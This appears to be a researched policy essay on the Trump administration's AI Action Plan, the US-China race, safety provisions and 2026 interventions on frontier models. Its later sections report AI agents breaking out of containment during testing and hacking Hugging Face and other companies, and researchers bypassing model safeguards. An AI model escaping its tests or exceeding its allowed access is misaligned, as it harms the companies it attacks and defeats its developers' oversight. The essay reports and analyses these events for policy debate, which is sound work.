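The government was divided. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) unusually announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had accused the Commerce Department of acting too late on Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China. If so, the race with China was not always the administration's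 first priority. Lutnick is due before the Senate committee on 17 December.

### How large is the American lead?

On 6 May 2025 Kratsios told the Fox Business programme *Mornings with Maria* that "we are No. 1" across the whole AI stack. He cited Nvidia for chips and OpenAI, Anthropic and Grok for models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump science director says US ‘dominating’ China in AI battle* (2025). He also considered the United States dominant in a third layer, applications.

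Trump officials estimated that the US led China in AI, but not by much. On 10 June 2025 Sacks said that China was "maybe" three to six months behind (Alper, 2025, *China is only 3-6 months behind US in AI, Trump official says*). The White House later explained that he meant models, and that Chinese chips were one to two years behind (TrendForce, *China Just 3-6 Months Behind US in AI Models*). On 20 June Sacks put Nvidia one and a half to two years ahead of Huawei (Fox Business, 2025, *Trump's top tech expert warns US can't get complacent in AI competition*).

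Taken literally, his later figure of six to nine months, which Moriarty reported in June 2026, means that the lead had grown since the previous summer, although Kratsios had told Fox News that China was catching up faster. These are rough guesses by people with a policy to defend, so the change may mean very little. Comparing when American and Chinese models first reached the same scores on the same tests would be more objective, but it would only measure model quality. China could be half a year behind on models and still win more customers abroad, or have more electricity for its data centres.

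### Does the idea of a race make AI less safe?

Critics of the race framing worry that it gives developers a reason to skimp on testing. Testing takes time, and a developer that delays a release loses customers, while much of the harm from a disaster caused by an untested model falls on other people. Each side therefore tests less than it would if it trusted its rival to wait, and its haste makes the rival hurry too. This can happen even if one side is far ahead, because each acts on what it believes about the other.

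Sacks warned against too much regulation both when he put the lead at three to six months and when he put it at six to nine. This gives the critics some support, because staying ahead doesn't make anyone safer if a bigger lead never leaves more room for caution.

Sacks answers that losing would be much worse. At the plan's launch he called the consequences of losing "unthinkable" (Fortune, 2025), and in January 2026 he warned that America could lose through "pessimism" (Bove, 2026). Kratsios told Fox News that China was one of the world's most sophisticated surveillance states and that AI underpinned its surveillance. If American developers alone slowed down, the world might get the same dangerous systems slightly later, from a government with fewer scruples about using them.

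This is a good argument against a long pause by one country alone, but a much weaker one against a few weeks of testing before a release, which would use up only a small part of a six-month lead. A short delay would also do little harm in a contest for market share, where price and service matter too, though it could do more if a single system gave its owner a decisive military advantage. Export controls make caution less risky still, because slowing Chinese developers gives American ones more time to test their models, while selling advanced chips to China reduces that time.

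## How was the plan received, and what did it say about AI risk?

Companies that stood to gain from the AI Action Plan welcomed it, and many public-interest groups opposed it. Policy researchers liked some of the proposals but doubted that the government had the staff and money to carry them out. The plan covered serious risks, such as AI models helping people build weapons, but left AI developers free to decide whether to cooperate. The administration intervened more in June 2026, when it restricted access to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI because of their hacking abilities.

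### Praise from companies and free-market groups

The day after the release, the White House published dozens of endorsements on a web page titled *Wide Acclaim for President Trump’s Visionary AI Action Plan*. Officials chose which statements to include, so the page shows who liked the plan and why, but not how common that opinion was.

Many of the reasons for praising the plan were commercial. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, said the plan would create the right regulatory environment for companies like Meta to invest in America. Chevron's chief executive, Mike Wirth, liked the faster permits and the emphasis on energy. The National Mining Association took the protection of existing power plants as proof that coal was "essential to U.S. AI leadership". Victoria Espinel of the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, instead welcomed the government's work on standards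 and testing.

Free-market groups cared most about regulation. Brent Gardner of Americans for Prosperity praised the plan for putting the American people, "not bureaucrats", in charge, and wanted Congress to write it into law. James Czerniawski of the Consumer Choice Center singled out the review of Federal Trade Commission cases, hoping it would end legal theories that delay new AI products. The conservative Heritage Foundation also welcomed the plan, though its spokesman, Wesley Hodges, wanted working families to share in the benefits.

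Anthropic endorsed the plan but asked for "appropriate attention to catastrophic risks" and strong export controls. It was pleased with the plans for safety testing and said many of the recommendations matched its own advice to OSTP.

### Criticism from public-interest groups and researchers

More than 90 labour, consumer, environmental and other groups backed a rival "People's AI Action Plan". They objected to technology and oil companies writing the rules for AI and wanted a policy that put workers and families first.

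Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) was more favourable. It found the early reaction "largely positive" and suggested this was because the plan had adopted many ideas from the most prominent organisations that answered OSTP's request for comments. Some of the praise therefore came from organisations whose own proposals were in the plan. CSET's main criticism was that the plan ignored immigration, although many respondents, including Google, had told OSTP that American AI depends on foreign talent.

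Scholars writing for Brookings disagreed more about what the plan lacked than about its aims. Landry Signé approved of cutting red tape but thought the plan paid too little attention to accountability and transparency. Ivan Lopez criticised its call for a "try-first" culture in healthcare, citing a review in which only 5% of studies of language models used data from real patient care. Judy Wang and Nicol Turner Lee noted that the plan left out copyright. Trump had addressed the subject in a speech, saying that paying for everything a model learns from was "not doable".

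Two of the Brookings scholars questioned whether the government could carry out the plan. It gives the National Science Foundation a large share of the research, but Raj Korpan pointed out that the administration had cancelled more than 1,600 of the foundation's active grants. Stephanie Pell doubted that agencies could recruit leading AI researchers so soon after mass dismissals of federal workers. For anyone who shares the plan's goals, these are probably the most damaging criticisms, because most of the plan's work on risk depends on expert staff in those agencies.

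### How Fox covered the release

Fox focused mostly on the race with China. The Fox Business article on the plan quotes Kaplan, who had appeared on *Fox & Friends* on 24 July. He said that America had to win if it wanted global AI standards to reflect American values. French Hill, a Republican congressman from Arkansas, discussed the plan and cryptocurrency legislation on *Mornings with Maria*. The article has one sentence on critics' concerns about safety, transparency and privacy. It doesn't name the critics, and the next sentence gives the administration's reply.

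Fox News Radio broadcast a longer warning that week from Tristan Harris, a former Google ethicist who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology. Harris urged companies to consider what faster and more capable models could do to "our workforce, our children, and our way of life", according to the programme note for Fox News' *Extra*. Fox recorded the interview shortly after an AI summit in Pennsylvania held days before the plan's release, so Harris may have been talking about the AI race in general rather than the plan.

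### What the plan says about risk

The plan's text in AGORA addresses risk in several places. It gives the most work to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing group within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce.

| Subject | Main recommendation | Who leads |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Research into why models behave as they do and how to control them | DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, with CAISI and NSF |
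| Model evaluation | Guidelines that help federal agencies test AI systems | NIST, including CAISI |
| National security | Tests of the most capable models for dangerous abilities | CAISI |
| Biosecurity | Screening of customers who order synthetic DNA | OSTP, for sharing data between suppliers |
| Cybersecurity | A centre for sharing information about threats | Department of Homeland Security |

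**Interpretability.** The plan acknowledges that developers often "cannot explain why a model produced a specific output", which makes AI hard to use where lives are at stake. DARPA's programme would also cover robustness, meaning a model's ability to withstand inputs designed to trick it. The plan also proposes a "hackathon" in which academics would look for security flaws.

Under the plan, NIST would improve the methods for testing AI, and CAISI would hold at least two meetings a year for agencies and researchers. Over time, regulators should "explore" using test results when they apply existing laws. On 24 July 2025, Kratsios said evaluations needed a common language. Without one, two developers can each call a model "safe" after running quite different tests. Shared terms would make results easier to compare, but someone would still have to decide which results are good enough.

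To assess national security risks, CAISI would work "in partnership with" developers to test whether frontier models (the most capable ones) can help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. The plan's rationale is that foreign adversaries' models will probably soon be able to do whatever American models can do now. CAISI would also check Chinese models for hidden "backdoors".

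An AI model could help someone design a dangerous virus, but that person would still need the genetic material to make it. The plan's biosecurity section would therefore require every institution with federal research funding to buy such material from suppliers that check both the DNA sequence and the customer. The plan calls for enforcement rather than "voluntary attestation", which makes this its strictest safety measure. However, the requirement applies directly to universities and laboratories, and only indirectly to the suppliers that want their business.

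The plan's new cybersecurity centre would pass warnings about AI-related threats to power companies, hospitals and other operators of critical infrastructure. NIST and the cybersecurity industry would prepare response teams for AI system failures, and federal agencies would revise their instructions for handling incidents.

None of these recommendations obliges an AI developer to test a model, publish the results or delay a release.

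### Did the plan take risk seriously?

Some people who worry about AI catastrophes were pleasantly surprised. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI risk, called the plan "pretty good" in the title of his review and preferred its recommendations to its rhetoric. Much in the text supports him. The plan calls for funding research on controlling AI and for a government body to test whether models could help with weapons, which an administration that only wanted speed would have had little reason to include.

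The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, welcomed the plan's recognition of risk but objected to its reliance on voluntary commitments. It warned that these could leave the country exposed to serious accidents and even loss of human control.

The disagreement is mostly about whether developers will cooperate when doing so would hurt their business. They have some reasons to, since the government is a large customer and its experts know things about weapons that companies don't. But a developer that is behind its rivals and short of money has the most to lose from a delay, and is also the most likely to skip a voluntary test. The critics were right about the plan's limits. If CAISI had found that a model could help an amateur make nerve gas, nothing in the plan would have stopped the developer from releasing it.

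### The order against "woke AI"

The plan was stricter about political bias. Agencies were to buy language models only from developers whose systems are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias", and NIST was to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its guide to managing AI risks. CSET noted that the guide did not specifically mention misinformation.

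Trump's order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" turned the purchasing rule into an instruction to agencies. It says the language models they buy should be "truth-seeking", which means giving accurate answers and admitting uncertainty, and "ideologically neutral", which means not favouring a political doctrine unless the user asks for it. As an example of the problem, the order cites an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and of America's founders. A supplier that breaks the contract terms and doesn't fix the problem may have to pay for its model's removal.

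Sorelle Friedler argued in the Brookings collection that every AI company decides what its models may produce, and that such decisions "are not for the government to make". She called the provision "remarkably heavy-handed" in a document mostly about removing rules. Turner Lee doubted that neutrality was possible, because models learn from biased online material and from their developers' choices.

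In the order itself, the administration accepts that the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market, but replies that when the government buys models for its own use, it has a duty not to buy inaccurate ones. The order also lets suppliers meet part of the requirement by disclosing the instructions they give a model.

The reply is convincing for clear factual errors, which any customer could reasonably refuse to pay for. It is less convincing on contested political questions, where an official still has to judge which answer is neutral. The order could also affect private users, because a developer may find it cheaper to change its model for everyone than to maintain a separate version for the government.

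### The June 2026 order on AI security

By the spring of 2026 the administration was worried about models that could find and exploit unknown flaws in software. Trump planned to sign an order on the subject on 21 May but called it off, saying that nothing should "get in the way of that lead" over China (WLRN, 2026). He reportedly made the decision after calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

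Trump signed a weaker version of the order on 2 June. The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before other trusted partners received it, while the final order allows 30, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Some in the industry had wanted 14 days.

The text of the order, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes a procedure with several steps:

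1. Agencies develop classified tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are "covered frontier models", after consulting officials who include Kratsios, as the president's science adviser.
3. Developers can choose to give the government early access to a covered model.
4. The government and the developer pick the trusted partners who will get the model before the public does, so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences.

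A separate section has the Treasury set up a clearinghouse to find software flaws and coordinate repairs.

The order keeps the plan's voluntary approach and states that the procedure does not authorize "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". But it moves the key decision from CAISI, a civilian body, to an intelligence agency. It covers only hacking, while the plan also called for tests for biological, chemical and nuclear dangers. The order is best read as a narrower, more definite version of one item in the plan.

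### Restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI

Ten days later the administration applied export controls to an American company's AI models. The plan had discussed such controls for chips and chip-making machines, but had not proposed this use of them.

On 12 June the Department of Commerce told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use its Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The rule covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Researchers had reportedly bypassed the models' safeguards and gained access to their full hacking abilities. Anthropic could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. On 26 June the department let selected partners use Mythos 5, and it later withdrew the controls altogether, as Fox Business'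 *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported.

The law firm considered the legal basis unusual. The department had held for years that using software over the internet was not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. One of Anthropic's customers sued. The June order's ban on compulsory licensing did not apply, since it covered only the order's own testing procedure.

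In the next intervention, Kratsios's office (OSTP) and the National Cyber Director's office asked OpenAI to limit the release of its GPT-5.6 model to partners approved by the government, according to an unnamed source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios called it the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI agreed, but said this was not how it wanted to release models in future. Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported that the administration lifted the restrictions in July after tests by CAISI.

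Kratsios had told Congress in January that regulating unproven harms could do more harm than good. The request to OpenAI didn't flatly contradict this, because by June there was evidence that similar models could write working attack code. But it departed sharply from letting companies release products first and writing rules later. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that the restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors, much the same argument the administration had used against regulation.

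The lack of published rules also bothered companies. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) described case-by-case interventions in which personalities and politics could matter as much as policy. The voluntary framework that the June order called for was ready by August, but the White House decided not to publish it. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that even much of the industry did not know which models the framework covered. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that it excludes open models and doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art". The exclusion fits the plan's support for open models, but early testing would be especially useful for them because nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it.

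### After the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The White House said it was monitoring the incident, Fox Business reported (Revell, 2026, *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment*). Anthropic then found that some of its own models had hacked into three companies.

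Trump said on 29 July, "We're looking at controls" (Mitchell, *Trump Reveals If He's Looking at AI Controls*, 2026). But he also said that the country must not "come in second to China", which he said had "virtually no controls". By then, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, had signed a petition for tools to "buy time to address emerging risks" (Semafor, *Trump eyes more AI restrictions following OpenAI's model going rogue*, 2026).

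The response angered people on the left and the right. In Reuters' *Trump’s tech ties come under fire after AI agents go rogue* (2026), Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, complained of "too cozy a relationship" between AI companies and government staff and called for at least a basic regulator. Democratic Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon accused Trump of trusting the billionaires who own AI companies and focusing on blocking state laws. Technology companies and their executives had given more than $300 million to support Trump's 2024 campaign and an allied political committee. That doesn't prove the donations bought a mild response, since Trump had used the argument about China all along.

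The June framework would probably not have prevented the break-in, because it gives officials access to a model shortly before its release, and these agents escaped during the company's own tests. Preventing that would take rules about how developers isolate and monitor models still in development, and neither the plan nor the June order required any.

Two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, the administration still relied on this voluntary framework, and Reuters reported that the framework's tests would cover only a few models.

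### What the public wanted

Polls from around the time of the plan suggest that most Americans wanted more caution than it offered. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 US adults in August 2024, 58% worried more that the government would do too little to regulate AI, while 21% worried more that it would do too much.

Gallup asked over 3,000 adults about the trade-off more directly in the spring of 2025. Four in five wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development, and only about one in ten preferred to develop AI as fast as possible with fewer rules. Gallup did not mention falling behind China, the downside that Kratsios and Trump stressed most, so support for rules might be lower among people who accept their argument. Both polls came before the break-ins of July 2026.
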